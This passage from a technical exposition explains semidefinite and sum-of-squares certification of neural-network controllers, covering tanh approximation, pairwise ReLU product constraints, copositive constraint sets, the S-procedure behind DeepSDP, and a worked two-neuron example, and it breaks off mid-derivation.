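The function $\tanh$ is not a polynomial, so polynomial inequalities cannot describe its graph exactly. Khalife and colleagues therefore approximate it by a polynomial $p$ with a proven error bound $\varepsilon$ and verify the candidate on the whole band $|y - p(z)| \le \varepsilon$. The band contains the graph of $\tanh$, so a proof for the band also holds for $\tanh$.

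They carried this out for $z$ between −20 and 20. Where $|z| \geq 6$, a constant is accurate enough, because $\tanh$ differs from its limit by less than 0.000013. They split the range between −6 and 6 into eight intervals at 0, ±1, ±2.5 and ±4, and approximated $\tanh$ on each by a degree-seven polynomial that matches it at selected points. The error bounds account for interpolation and for rounding the coefficients. Each candidate must pass the test on all eight intervals and both outer ranges.

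The candidates came from four overlapping stretches of the left half of the curve. Those fitted from −4 to −1.5 and from −2 to 0 bound $\tanh$ from above, and those fitted from −2 to −0.7 and from −1.2 to −0.5 bound it from below. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, replacing $(z, y)$ with $(-z, -y)$ turns each constraint into a valid one for the right half, which gives eight fitted constraints. The ninth is $1 - y^2 \ge 0$, which needs no numerical proof. Khalife and colleagues also checked the constraints in Frama-C, a platform for program verification, with two SMT solvers.

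The nine constraints apply to every $\tanh$ neuron whose pre-activation bounds lie within the verified range, so they need to be fitted and proved only once. Each neuron still needs its own nine multipliers, compared with two for the sector constraint and $1 - y^2 \ge 0$, so the tighter output bounds take more computation. The same procedure works for other functions of one variable. For an actuator that saturates at ±1, with commands between −5 and 5, Khalife and colleagues obtained four fitted constraints plus $1 - y^2 \ge 0$. This function is piecewise linear, so the proof needs no approximation band.

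For engineers who can still choose the activation function, *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) proposes a replacement for $\tanh$. Like $\tanh$, it is smooth, odd and increasing, with limits −1 and 1, but polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph exactly. Sum-of-squares proofs for a controller trained with this function therefore don't need an error band. For an existing $\tanh$ controller, the replacement can only be part of an approximate description.

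## Constraints that link neurons to one another

Three quadratic constraints describe a single ReLU exactly, but the certified bound for a network of such neurons can still be far from the true maximum. The earlier two-neuron network shows this once the input range is wide enough for both neurons to switch:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x+1) - \max(0, x), \qquad -2 \le x \le 2 .$$

Its largest output is 1, but the exact constraints for the two neurons, together with $x^2 \le 4$, only prove a bound of $(1+\sqrt{5})/2 \approx 1.618$.

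For any given $x$, the constraints leave only one possible value for $y_1$ and one for $y_2$. But a certificate uses only their weighted sum, so it cannot exclude values that satisfy the constraints on average. Consider two cases with equal weight, where $z_1 = x + 1$ and $z_2 = x$:

| | $x$ | $y_1$ (true value) | $y_2$ (true value) | $y_1(z_1 - y_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2 | 2.618 (3) | 0 (2) | 1 |
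| Case B | −2 | 0.618 (0) | 0 (0) | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 1.618 | 0 | 0 |

The network can produce neither case, but both satisfy $x^2 = 4$ and $y_2(z_2 - y_2) = 0$, and the averages over the two cases satisfy all the other constraints. A certificate for the limit $d$ shows that $d - (y_1 - y_2)$ is at least the weighted sum of the constraints for all values of $x$, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Averaging this over the two cases gives $d - 1.618 \ge 0$, so no choice of multipliers can prove a limit below 1.618. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, attribute the gaps in semidefinite relaxations to this effect. The relaxation enforces a constraint on a sum of several candidate vectors, so violations by individual vectors can cancel out.

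### Comparing the slopes of two neurons

The slope constraint can rule out such combinations if its two points belong to different neurons $i$ and $j$ with the same activation function:

$$\big(y_i - y_j - \alpha(z_i - z_j)\big)\big(y_i - y_j - \beta(z_i - z_j)\big) \le 0 .$$

In the example, $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ and $z_1 - z_2 = 1$. With $f = y_1 - y_2$, the constraint becomes $f(1 - f) \ge 0$, which limits $f$ to between 0 and 1. The identity

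$$1 - f = (1-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

turns this into a certificate. The square is never negative, and the other term is the linking constraint with multiplier 1. This one constraint proves the exact bound of 1, even without the limits on $x$.

Fazlyab and colleagues call this a constraint for repeated nonlinearities. They give each pair of neurons a multiplier $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$ and add up the inequalities, which yields

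$$\begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} -2\alpha\beta T & (\alpha+\beta) T \\ (\alpha+\beta) T & -2T \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \end{bmatrix} \ge 0, \qquad T = \sum_{i<j} \lambda_{ij} (e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top .$$

The vector $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so $v^\top T v = \sum_{i<j} \lambda_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$ for every vector $v$. For two neurons,

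$$T = \lambda_{12} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

With slopes between 0 and 1, the whole inequality shortens to $2\,y^\top T (z - y) \ge 0$.

The derivation uses only the slope limits, so it works for $\tanh$ and the sigmoid as well as for ReLU. For $\tanh$ there is a second constraint per pair. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, the point $(-z_j, -y_j)$ also lies on the graph, and comparing it with $(z_i, y_i)$ gives

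$$(y_i + y_j)\big(z_i + z_j - y_i - y_j\big) \ge 0 .$$

Pre-activation bounds can also show that two ReLU neurons are both always active, in which case the slope between their points is exactly 1, or both always inactive, in which case it is exactly 0. Either way, the constraint becomes an equation, so $\lambda_{ij}$ may have either sign.

Fazlyab and colleagues tested the constraint on random ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs and ten neurons per layer, enclosing the output set in a six-sided polytope. Linking neurons made the polytope tighter, especially for deeper networks. The gain came from pairs in different layers, and they saw no loosening when they dropped the links within each layer. Most of the remaining links were also redundant, but they had no method for predicting which ones would matter. Such a method would help because the number of pairs grows quadratically with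 the number of neurons, and the 48 hidden neurons of their predictive-control network already form 1,128 pairs.

The result for neurons in the same layer is an observation about the test networks and does not hold in general. In the example above, linking the two neurons in the same layer removes the entire gap. Their pre-activations differ by a constant because they have the same input weight, and two neurons in a small random network are unlikely to share an input weight.

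### Products of two ReLUs

ReLU neurons satisfy stronger linking constraints than the slope condition. Every ReLU output satisfies $y_i \ge 0$ and $y_i - z_i \ge 0$. The product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative, so any two neurons satisfy

$$y_1 y_2 \ge 0, \qquad (y_1 - z_1)(y_2 - z_2) \ge 0, \qquad y_1(y_2 - z_2) \ge 0, \qquad y_2(y_1 - z_1) \ge 0 .$$

*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) combines the same two properties into quadratic constraints for whole layers. A certificate cannot multiply constraints together, so supplying the products gives the solver constraints it could not otherwise use.

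The slope constraint is a special case. Write $p_i = y_i$ for the positive part of the pre-activation and $n_i = y_i - z_i$ for the size of its negative part, so that $z_i = p_i - n_i$. For slopes between 0 and 1, the slope constraint says that

$$(y_1 - y_2)\big(z_1 - z_2 - y_1 + y_2\big) = -(p_1 - p_2)(n_1 - n_2) = p_1 n_2 + p_2 n_1 - p_1 n_1 - p_2 n_2$$

is nonnegative. The last two terms are zero because a number cannot have both a positive and a negative part. What remains is the sum of two of the four products. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove this for any number of neurons: once the products are available, slope constraints add nothing.

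### The complete set and copositive matrices

This raises the question of whether ReLU satisfies further quadratic constraints that nobody has listed. Vahedi Noori and colleagues answer it by characterizing all of them. For $n$ neurons, their complete set contains every symmetric matrix $M$ with

$$\begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } y = \max(0, z).$$

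For one neuron, the quadratic form is $p z^2 + 2q zy + r y^2$. If $z$ is negative, then $y = 0$ and the form equals $p z^2$. If $z$ is positive, then $y = z$ and the form equals $(p + 2q + r) z^2$. The constraint is therefore valid exactly when $p \ge 0$ and $p + 2q + r \ge 0$.

With several neurons, the same argument runs through every combination of signs. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with the sign of each pre-activation, 1 or −1, and let $a_i = |z_i|$. Then $z = Da$ and $y = \tfrac{1}{2}(I + D)a$, and the quadratic form becomes

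$$a^\top M_D\, a, \qquad M_D = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(I+D) \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} D \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(I+D) \end{bmatrix}.$$

This number must be nonnegative for every $a$ with nonnegative entries. A matrix with this property is called copositive. It is a weaker requirement than positive semidefiniteness, which also covers vectors with negative entries. For instance,

$$\begin{bmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \end{bmatrix} = 2 v_1 v_2$$

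is nonnegative whenever both entries are, but equals −2 at $(1, -1)$. The matrix is copositive without being positive semidefinite. Requiring positive semidefiniteness instead would rule out the product constraints, which have this form.

A matrix $M$ belongs to the complete set exactly when $M_D$ is copositive for all $2^n$ sign patterns. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also show that only ReLU and its mirror image, $\min(0, z)$, satisfy every constraint in the set. A quadratic form in $z$ and $y$ alone cannot distinguish these functions because it has the same value at $(z, y)$ and $(-z, -y)$. DeepSDP can distinguish them because its vector includes a constant entry 1, which allows the linear constraint $y \ge 0$.

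The complete set is hard to use for two reasons. First, the number of sign patterns doubles with each neuron, from 1,024 for ten neurons to about 280 trillion for 48. This equals the number of mode combinations that make exact verification require so much computation. Second, even a single pattern is difficult, because deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete and so has no known polynomial-time test.

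The usual remedy is to require the matrix to be a sum $S + N$, with $S$ positive semidefinite and all entries of $N$ nonnegative. Such a sum is always copositive, since the quadratic forms of both terms are nonnegative on nonnegative vectors. An SDP solver can search for $S$ and $N$. Every copositive matrix up to size 4×4 has this form, but from size 5×5 onwards some do not, so the requirement can exclude valid constraints.

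Brown and colleagues encounter the same difficulty, but start from an exact formulation. They write ReLU verification as a linear problem over completely positive matrices, which are sums of terms $vv^\top$ in which every $v$ has only nonnegative entries. The ReLU condition sets the sum of the products $p_1 n_1$ over all candidate vectors to zero. None of these products can be negative, so each must be zero and violations cannot cancel. The exact formulation therefore excludes case A above, where $n_1 = 2.618 - 3 = -0.382$, but it is as hard to solve as the original problem. Requiring only that the matrix be positive semidefinite with nonnegative entries makes the problem tractable but allows cancellation again. Brown and colleagues point to a known sequence of tighter semidefinite relaxations between these two formulations.

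One formulation is exact because it puts the neurons and the input constraints into the same matrix. The complete set of constraints describes only the activation functions, so a certificate that combines it with constraints on the disturbance set can still be conservative.

### A cheaper subset and what it gives up

Vahedi Noori and colleagues also give a subset that avoids the sign patterns. It combines the equation $y_i(z_i - y_i) = 0$ for each neuron with a single copositive matrix $Q$ of size $2n$:

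$$2\sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i(z_i - y_i) + \begin{bmatrix} y - z \\ y \end{bmatrix}^\top Q \begin{bmatrix} y - z \\ y \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

The $\lambda_i$ may have either sign. In practice, $Q$ is again a sum $S + N$. If the certificate works with $S$, it also works without it, because the quadratic form of $S$ is nonnegative for all values of $z$ and $y$, including impossible ones. The useful entries of $N$ are the multipliers of the product constraints, so the relaxed subset amounts to giving the solver all pairwise products.

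Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared the subset with the complete set on a feedback loop containing four ReLUs. They scaled the effect of the ReLUs by a factor and looked for the largest factor at which they could still prove stability. This was about 0.70 with the subset and about 1.10 with the complete set. The relaxation loses nothing for the complete set here, because the matrices $M_D$ are only 4×4. For the subset, $Q$ is 8×8, and relaxing it may account for part of the difference.

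In a second example they bounded a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. Multiplying this constant by the size of a sensor error bounds the resulting error in the control action. For a network with three inputs and three hidden neurons, standard slope constraints gave a bound of 1.2528. A version of the complete set that compares two inputs gave 1.1817, which matches to four decimals the largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random input pairs. Both examples are tiny, and a typical controller has too many sign patterns for the same calculation.

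In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) link ReLU values at different time steps in recurrent networks, which keep an internal memory. They prove that including more past steps never worsens the optimal bound on how strongly such a network can amplify a disturbance. The 2024 paper also covers MaxMin, an activation function that returns the larger and the smaller of two pre-activations. The complete set of constraints for MaxMin needs only two positive semidefinite conditions and no copositive matrices.

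### Linking neurons in blocks

Even a modestly sized network has too many pairwise products. Each pair of neurons has four, so the controller with 48 hidden neurons has 4,512. Khalife and colleagues therefore divide the neurons into blocks and apply the relaxed subset to each block separately. With at most ten neurons per block, the same controller would need five blocks and 832 products.

The blocks contain only unstable neurons. The simplest way to form them is to take these neurons in order, in which case a block may extend across two layers. Another way is to group neurons of the same layer whose input weights point in similar directions. This may help because, as the two-neuron example suggests, similar weights keep the difference between two pre-activations small, so the slope constraint limits the difference between the outputs more tightly.

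### Carrying polytopes through the layers

Blocks improve the description of the activation functions but not the pre-activation bounds. To improve those bounds, Khalife and colleagues replace the boxes of interval propagation with polytopes $A y \le b$, choosing the face directions (the rows of $A$) in advance.

For each face, Khalife and colleagues solve an SDP to find the smallest valid offset in $b$. These SDPs use the exact single-neuron constraints and the current bounds, but no blocks, because the gain would not justify the extra computation. For each neuron in the next layer, they then solve two linear programs to find the smallest and largest pre-activation over the polytope. They intersect this range with the interval bounds and remove any neurons that no longer switch. They repeat these steps for the next layer.

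The choice of faces determines which relations the polytope preserves. Faces in the directions $\pm e_i$ alone give a box. Adding $\pm e_i \pm e_j$ bounds the sums and differences of pairs. These bounds prevent the loss in the earlier example, where one layer rotates a square by 45 degrees and the next rotates it back. They describe the rotated square, $|v_1| + |v_2| \le \sqrt{2}$, exactly. The second rotation produces $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$, whose maximum is 1 over the polytope and 2 over the box.

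Adding faces for all pairs takes a lot of computation. An option that takes less uses the singular vectors of the next weight matrix that have the largest singular values, which are the directions the next layer amplifies most.

### Results on the collision-avoidance networks

Khalife and colleagues tested the scheme on the ACAS Xu networks, using blocks of at most ten neurons and 25 singular vectors per layer along with the box faces. The disturbance set was the input region of property $\phi_1$, which requires the first output to stay at or below 1,500. They compared three versions of the SDP. The first two use pre-activation bounds from interval propagation, and the third uses the polytopes. The table lists the average width of the certified interval for each output.

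| Output | Single-neuron constraints | With blocks | With blocks and polytope propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182.2 | 128.2 | 93.1 |
| 2 | 150.0 | 107.9 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 156.3 | 110.9 | 77.4 |
| 4 | 179.5 | 126.4 | 89.2 |
| 5 | 172.2 | 120.5 | 87.0 |

For the first output, blocks narrow the interval by 30 percent, and polytope propagation narrows the resulting interval by another 27 percent. Together they cut the width roughly in half for every output, and the final intervals are narrower than those of the three other tools in the comparison. But blocks alone raise solver time from about 8 to 239 seconds per bound.

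Polytope propagation matters most in the deeper layers. In this experiment, it narrowed the pre-activation intervals by 39.3 percent in the fifth hidden layer and 61.9 percent in the sixth. Adding faces for pairs of neurons increased the reduction in the sixth layer to 96–98 percent. Khalife and colleagues do not report output widths for polytope propagation without blocks, so it is unclear how much of the total gain the polytopes could achieve alone.

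The gain from blocks also qualifies the earlier finding that links within a layer are useless. In layers much wider than ten neurons, both ways of forming blocks mostly group neurons of the same layer, yet the intervals shrank by almost a third. This difference could arise because product constraints are stronger than the slope constraints that Fazlyab and colleagues tested, or because trained networks may contain more neurons with related weights than random ones. Neither paper tests both kinds of constraint on the same network.

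## The matrix inequality that certifies the output

A certificate multiplies each quadratic constraint on the disturbance set and the neurons by its own multiplier and adds the results, so that the sum rules out an unsafe output. One ReLU is enough to show the argument, because a network with many layers uses the same argument with larger matrices.

### The S-procedure on one neuron

Take $y = \max(0, x)$ with $|x| \le 1$ and the claim that $y \le 1$. The disturbance set gives $1 - x^2 \ge 0$, and the neuron gives $y(x - y) = 0$. The following identity proves the claim:

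$$(1 - x^2) + 2y(x - y) + 2(y - 1) = -(x - y)^2 - (y - 1)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is at most zero for all real numbers $x$ and $y$. If $x$ is an actual input to the neuron and $y$ is the corresponding output, the first term on the left is nonnegative and the second is zero. The third term therefore cannot be positive, so $y \le 1$.

Control theorists call this the S-procedure. Suppose that the claim is $q_0(v) \le 0$, and that it only needs to hold where the quadratic functions $q_1(v), \dots, q_m(v)$ are all nonnegative. It is enough to find multipliers $\tau_i \ge 0$ with

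$$q_0(v) + \sum_{i=1}^m \tau_i\, q_i(v) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } v .$$

The multiplier of an equation may have either sign. The condition now covers every vector $v$, so it is an LMI in the multipliers. For the single ReLU, with $v = (x, y, 1)$, it reads

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

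The three matrices belong to the disturbance set, the neuron and the claim.

In this small case, we can find the multipliers by hand. Let $\gamma$ be the multiplier of $1 - x^2$ and $2\lambda$ the multiplier of $y(x-y)$. At the worst case, $x = y = 1$, the weighted sum is zero. Since the sum must not be positive anywhere, it has a maximum there, so both its derivatives vanish. The derivative in $x$ is $-2\gamma + 2\lambda$ and the derivative in $y$ is $-2\lambda + 2$, so $\gamma = \lambda = 1$. No choice of multipliers can certify a false claim. For the claim $y \le 0.9$, for example, the sum at $x = y = 1$ is 0.2 with any multipliers.

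The S-procedure is always sound, but it can fail to prove a true claim. Yakubovich was the first to give conditions under which it can prove every true claim. In the best-known case, there is a single constraint $q_1(v) \ge 0$ that some point satisfies strictly, and a suitable multiplier exists whenever the claim is true. This guarantee does not extend to several constraints in general. A fast method that was always exact for quadratic constraints would be surprising, because the equation $x^2 = x$ forces $x$ to be 0 or 1, so the method would also solve integer programming.

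Fazlyab and colleagues cite *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* by Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994) for the use of the S-procedure in control theory.

### Stacking the whole network in one vector

For a network, $v$ contains the input, the outputs of all hidden neurons and the constant 1:

$$v = (x^0, x^1, \dots, x^\ell, 1).$$

The vector $v$ does not need separate entries for the pre-activations, which are affine functions of the previous layer, or for the control action, which is an affine function of the last hidden layer. With $n$ hidden neurons, $v$ has $n_x + n + 1$ entries, so the predictive-control network with 2 inputs and 48 neurons leads to a 51×51 matrix.

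Let $z$ be the vector of all pre-activations and $y$ the vector of all neuron outputs, both listed layer by layer. Three matrices extract from $v$ what the constraints need:

$$E_{\rm in}\, v = (x, 1), \qquad E_{\rm mid}\, v = (z, y, 1), \qquad E_{\rm out}\, v = (x, f(x), 1).$$

Their entries are zeros, ones, weights and biases. With two hidden layers, for example,

$$E_{\rm mid} = \begin{bmatrix} W^0 & 0 & 0 & b^0 \\ 0 & W^1 & 0 & b^1 \\ 0 & I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

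The first two rows compute the pre-activations, the next two copy the neuron outputs, and the last copies the constant. The equations of all hidden layers then reduce to $y = \phi(z)$. The network now looks like a single layer of $n$ neurons, so constraints can link neurons in different layers as easily as neurons in the same layer.

Each part of the certificate starts as a small matrix. $P$ describes the disturbance set, $Q$ the activation functions and $S$ the claim. Multiplying each from both sides makes it act on $v$:

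$$M_{\rm in}(P) = E_{\rm in}^\top P\, E_{\rm in}, \qquad M_{\rm mid}(Q) = E_{\rm mid}^\top Q\, E_{\rm mid}, \qquad M_{\rm out}(S) = E_{\rm out}^\top S\, E_{\rm out}.$$

The weights and biases appear only in the outer factors, which are known. All three matrices are therefore linear in $P$, $Q$ and $S$, and hence in the multipliers inside $P$ and $Q$.

### The DeepSDP theorem

The theorem of Fazlyab and colleagues is the S-procedure for these three matrices. Suppose that the disturbance set $\mathcal{X}$ satisfies the QC given by $P$ and the activation functions satisfy the QC given by $Q$. If

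$$M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) + M_{\rm out}(S) \preceq 0,$$

then

$$(E_{\rm out} v)^\top S\,(E_{\rm out} v) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X},$$

where $E_{\rm out} v = (x, f(x), 1)$.

For the proof, take any $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$, evaluate the network and write the input, all neuron outputs and the constant 1 into $v$. Multiplying the LMI by $v^\top$ from the left and $v$ from the right gives three numbers whose sum is at most zero. They are

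$$v^\top M_{\rm in}(P)\, v = (E_{\rm in} v)^\top P\,(E_{\rm in} v), \qquad v^\top M_{\rm mid}(Q)\, v = (E_{\rm mid} v)^\top Q\,(E_{\rm mid} v)$$

and $v^\top M_{\rm out}(S)\, v$, which is the quadratic form in the claim. The first is nonnegative because $E_{\rm in} v = (x, 1)$ and $x$ lies in $\mathcal{X}$, and the second because $E_{\rm mid} v = (z, \phi(z), 1)$. The third therefore cannot be positive. This completes the proof.

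The proof uses the LMI only for vectors that the network can produce from an input in $\mathcal{X}$, but the LMI must hold for every vector, including those whose neuron outputs are unrelated to the input. This is why a solver can check it, and why it may fail even when the claim is true.

For the face $c^\top u \le d$ of a safe region, the matrix of the claim is

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & c \\ 0 & c^\top & -2d \end{bmatrix}, \quad \text{with quadratic form } 2\big(c^\top f(x) - d\big).$$

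The first row and column correspond to the measurement $x$. If they are nonzero, the claim can relate the action to the measurement, for instance by requiring the network to stay close to a given linear controller.

Each additional constraint on the neurons adds a term with its own multiplier to $M_{\rm mid}$. Khalife and colleagues' version of the inequality, for example, has separate terms for the fitted constraints on the activation function and for the pre-activation bounds. Adding constraints cannot worsen the best bound, because the solver can set their multipliers to zero.

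### The smallest limit that the method can prove

With the limit $d$ fixed, the LMI is a yes-or-no question. For the cart, one sets $d = 10$ and asks the solver for multipliers. But $d$ also enters the LMI linearly, so it can be another unknown. The SDP

$$\min_{P,\,Q,\,d}\ d \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) + M_{\rm out}(S) \preceq 0$$

then finds the smallest limit that these constraints can prove. The result is more informative than a yes, because it includes the safety margin. If the SDP returned 9.4 newtons for the cart, the same certificate would also cover an amplifier that adds up to half a newton.

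The claim has a fixed weight in the inequality. If the weight were also unknown, it would multiply the unknown $d$, and the condition would no longer be an LMI. Fixing the weight loses no generality, because dividing the whole inequality by a positive number gives an equivalent one.

### A network with two neurons

The following network is small enough to work out on paper and still shows where the bounds become loose:

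$$u = y_1 + y_2, \qquad y_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad y_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad |x_1| \le 1,\ |x_2| \le 1 .$$

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, use the same two neurons to compare linear and semidefinite relaxations. Writing $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ for the pre-activations and using $\max(0,z) = \tfrac12(z + |z|)$ gives

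$$u = x_1 + \tfrac12\big(|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|\big) = x_1 + \max(|x_1|, |x_2|).$$

The true maximum is therefore 2, which the network reaches whenever $x_1 = 1$.

Interval propagation bounds both pre-activations between −2 and 2. Each neuron's output is then at most 2, so the bound on $u$ is 4.

The triangle relaxation is a linear description of ReLU. For a pre-activation between $s < 0$ and $t > 0$, it keeps $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$ and adds the line through the two ends of the graph as an upper limit:

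$$y \le \frac{t}{t - s}\,(z - s).$$

These three inequalities define a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Here $s = -2$ and $t = 2$, so $y_i \le \tfrac12 z_i + 1$. Adding the two upper limits gives $u \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$. The relaxation cannot prove a bound below 3, since it allows $y_1 = y_2 = 1.5$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where both neurons actually return 1.

#### The certificate from single-neuron constraints

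DeepSDP with the constraints of the box and of each ReLU proves $d = 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.414$. The certificate is

$$\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)(1 - x_1^2) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1 - x_2^2) + \sqrt2\, y_1(z_1 - y_1) + \sqrt2\, y_2(z_2 - y_2) + 2(u - d) \le 0 .$$

In matrix form, with $v = (x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2, 1)$ and $a = 1/\sqrt2$, this is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1-a & 0 & a & a & 0 \\ 0 & -a & a & -a & 0 \\ a & a & -2a & 0 & 1 \\ a & -a & 0 & -2a & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 & -1-2a \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

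To check it, let $t = y_1 - y_2$, a new use of the letter, and recall that $u = y_1 + y_2$. Then

$$y_1 z_1 + y_2 z_2 = x_1 u + x_2 t, \qquad y_1^2 + y_2^2 = \tfrac12(u^2 + t^2).$$

The expression splits into a part with $x_2$ and $t$ and a part with $x_1$ and $u$. The first part is

$$-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}x_2^2 + \sqrt2\, x_2 t - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}t^2 = -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x_2 - t)^2 .$$

The constant terms add up to $1 + \sqrt2 - 2d = -(1 + \sqrt2)$, so the second part is

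$$-\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)x_1^2 + \sqrt2\, x_1 u - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}u^2 + 2u - (1 + \sqrt2)$$

$$= -\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)\big(x_1 - (\sqrt2 - 1)u\big)^2 - (\sqrt2 - 1)\big(u - 1 - \sqrt2\big)^2 .$$

Both parts are negatives of sums of squares, so the left-hand side of the certificate is never positive. On the box, all its terms except $2(u-d)$ are nonnegative, so $u \le 1 + \sqrt2$.

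No other choice of multipliers does better. As in the earlier example with a bound of 1.618, two impossible cases show this:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y_1$ (true value) | $y_2$ (true value) | $u$ (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 1 | 1.707 (2) | 0.707 (0) | 2.414 (2) |
| Case B | 1 | −1 | 0.707 (0) | 1.707 (2) | 2.414 (2) |

In case A, $y_1(z_1 - y_1)$ is 0.5 and $y_2(z_2 - y_2)$ is −0.5. In case B, the values are swapped. On average, both equations and all the inequalities hold, so every certificate must allow $u = 2.414$.

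The SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues searches for such combinations directly. It replaces the matrix $vv^\top$, which contains all products of two entries of $v$, with any positive semidefinite matrix that meets the same linear conditions, and maximises the output over these matrices. Each such matrix is, up to scaling, an average over cases like A and B. With the same constraints, this SDP and the search for multipliers are dual to each other. Any feasible multipliers therefore prove an upper bound on the output, and this bound can't be lower than the output value at any feasible matrix.

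#### Linking the two neurons

The two cases also show that some additional constraints would not help. The averages already satisfy interval bounds on the pre-activations and outputs. They also satisfy the triangle's upper lines, since the average of each $y_i$ is 1.207 and the line allows values up to 1.5. The slope constraint between the two neurons closed the whole gap in the earlier example, but it would not help here because both cases already satisfy it.

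The product $(y_1 - z_1)(y_2 - z_2) \ge 0$ fails in both. In case A it equals $(1.707 - 2)(0.707 - 0) \approx -0.207$, and case B gives the same number. Adding this constraint with the multiplier $\sqrt3$ proves $d = 4/\sqrt3 \approx 2.309$:

$$\sqrt3\,(1 - x_1^2) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(1 - x_2^2) + \sqrt3 \sum_{i=1}^2 y_i(z_i - y_i) + \sqrt3\,(y_1 - z_1)(y_2 - z_2) + 2(u - d) \le 0 .$$

In terms of $u$ and $t$, the product is

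$$(y_1 - z_1)(y_2 - z_2) = \tfrac14(u^2 - t^2) - x_1 u + x_2 t + x_1^2 - x_2^2 .$$

Its terms in $x_1^2$ and $x_1 u$ cancel those from the other constraints, so $x_1$ drops out. What remains is

$$-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}u^2 + 2u - \tfrac{4}{\sqrt3} - \tfrac{4}{\sqrt3}x_2^2 + 2\sqrt3\, x_2 t - \tfrac{3\sqrt3}{4}t^2 = -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\Big(u - \tfrac{4}{\sqrt3}\Big)^2 - \tfrac{4}{\sqrt3}\Big(x_2 - \tfrac34 t\Big)^2 .$$

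Adding the other three products of the two ReLUs does not lower the bound further, because four equally weighted fictitious cases, all with $u = 4/\sqrt3$, satisfy them and all the earlier constraints on average. The four cases pair each of $x_2 = \pm 1$ with each of $x_1 = 0.962 \pm 0.272$, and all have $t = \tfrac43 x_2$.

#### Three actuator limits

Whether the extra constraint matters depends on the actuator. The table compares the bounds with three possible limits on $u$, all of which the network satisfies.

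| Method | Bound on $u$ | Limit 2.5 | Limit 2.35 | Limit 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | not proved | not proved | not proved |
| Triangle relaxation | 3 | not proved | not proved | not proved |
| Single-neuron constraints | 2.414 | proved | not proved | not proved |
| With the product constraint | 2.309 | proved | proved | not proved |

The first certificate proves that a limit of 2.5 is safe, so the product constraint would only add computation. For a limit of 2.35, the proof needs the product constraint. A limit of 2.2 is also safe, but neither certificate proves it.

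Splitting the disturbance box into ten strips is enough to prove $u \le 2.2$. On a strip where $x_2$ lies between $p$ and $p + 0.2$, interval propagation gives $y_1 \le 1 + p + 0.2$ and $y_2 \le 1 - p$, so $u \le 2.2$. Interval propagation is the crudest method, but with splitting it proves a bound that the SDP with all pairwise products fails to prove on the whole box.

#### Why the semidefinite bound beats the triangle, and when it does not

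Raghunathan and colleagues explain the SDP's advantage over the triangle relaxation by considering a fixed input. The triangle relaxation limits $y_1$ using only $z_1$ and $y_2$ using only $z_2$, so it allows both neurons to take their largest permitted values together. The SDP places both outputs in one matrix with $x_1$ and $x_2$, and requiring that matrix to be positive semidefinite restricts the outputs jointly.

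They also point out that the order reverses for a ReLU on its own, where the triangle is tighter. Take $-1 \le x \le 2$ and the function $y - \tfrac23 x$. The triangle's upper line gives its true maximum, $\tfrac23$. The single-neuron quadratic constraints only give $\tfrac{17}{24} \approx 0.708$, with the certificate

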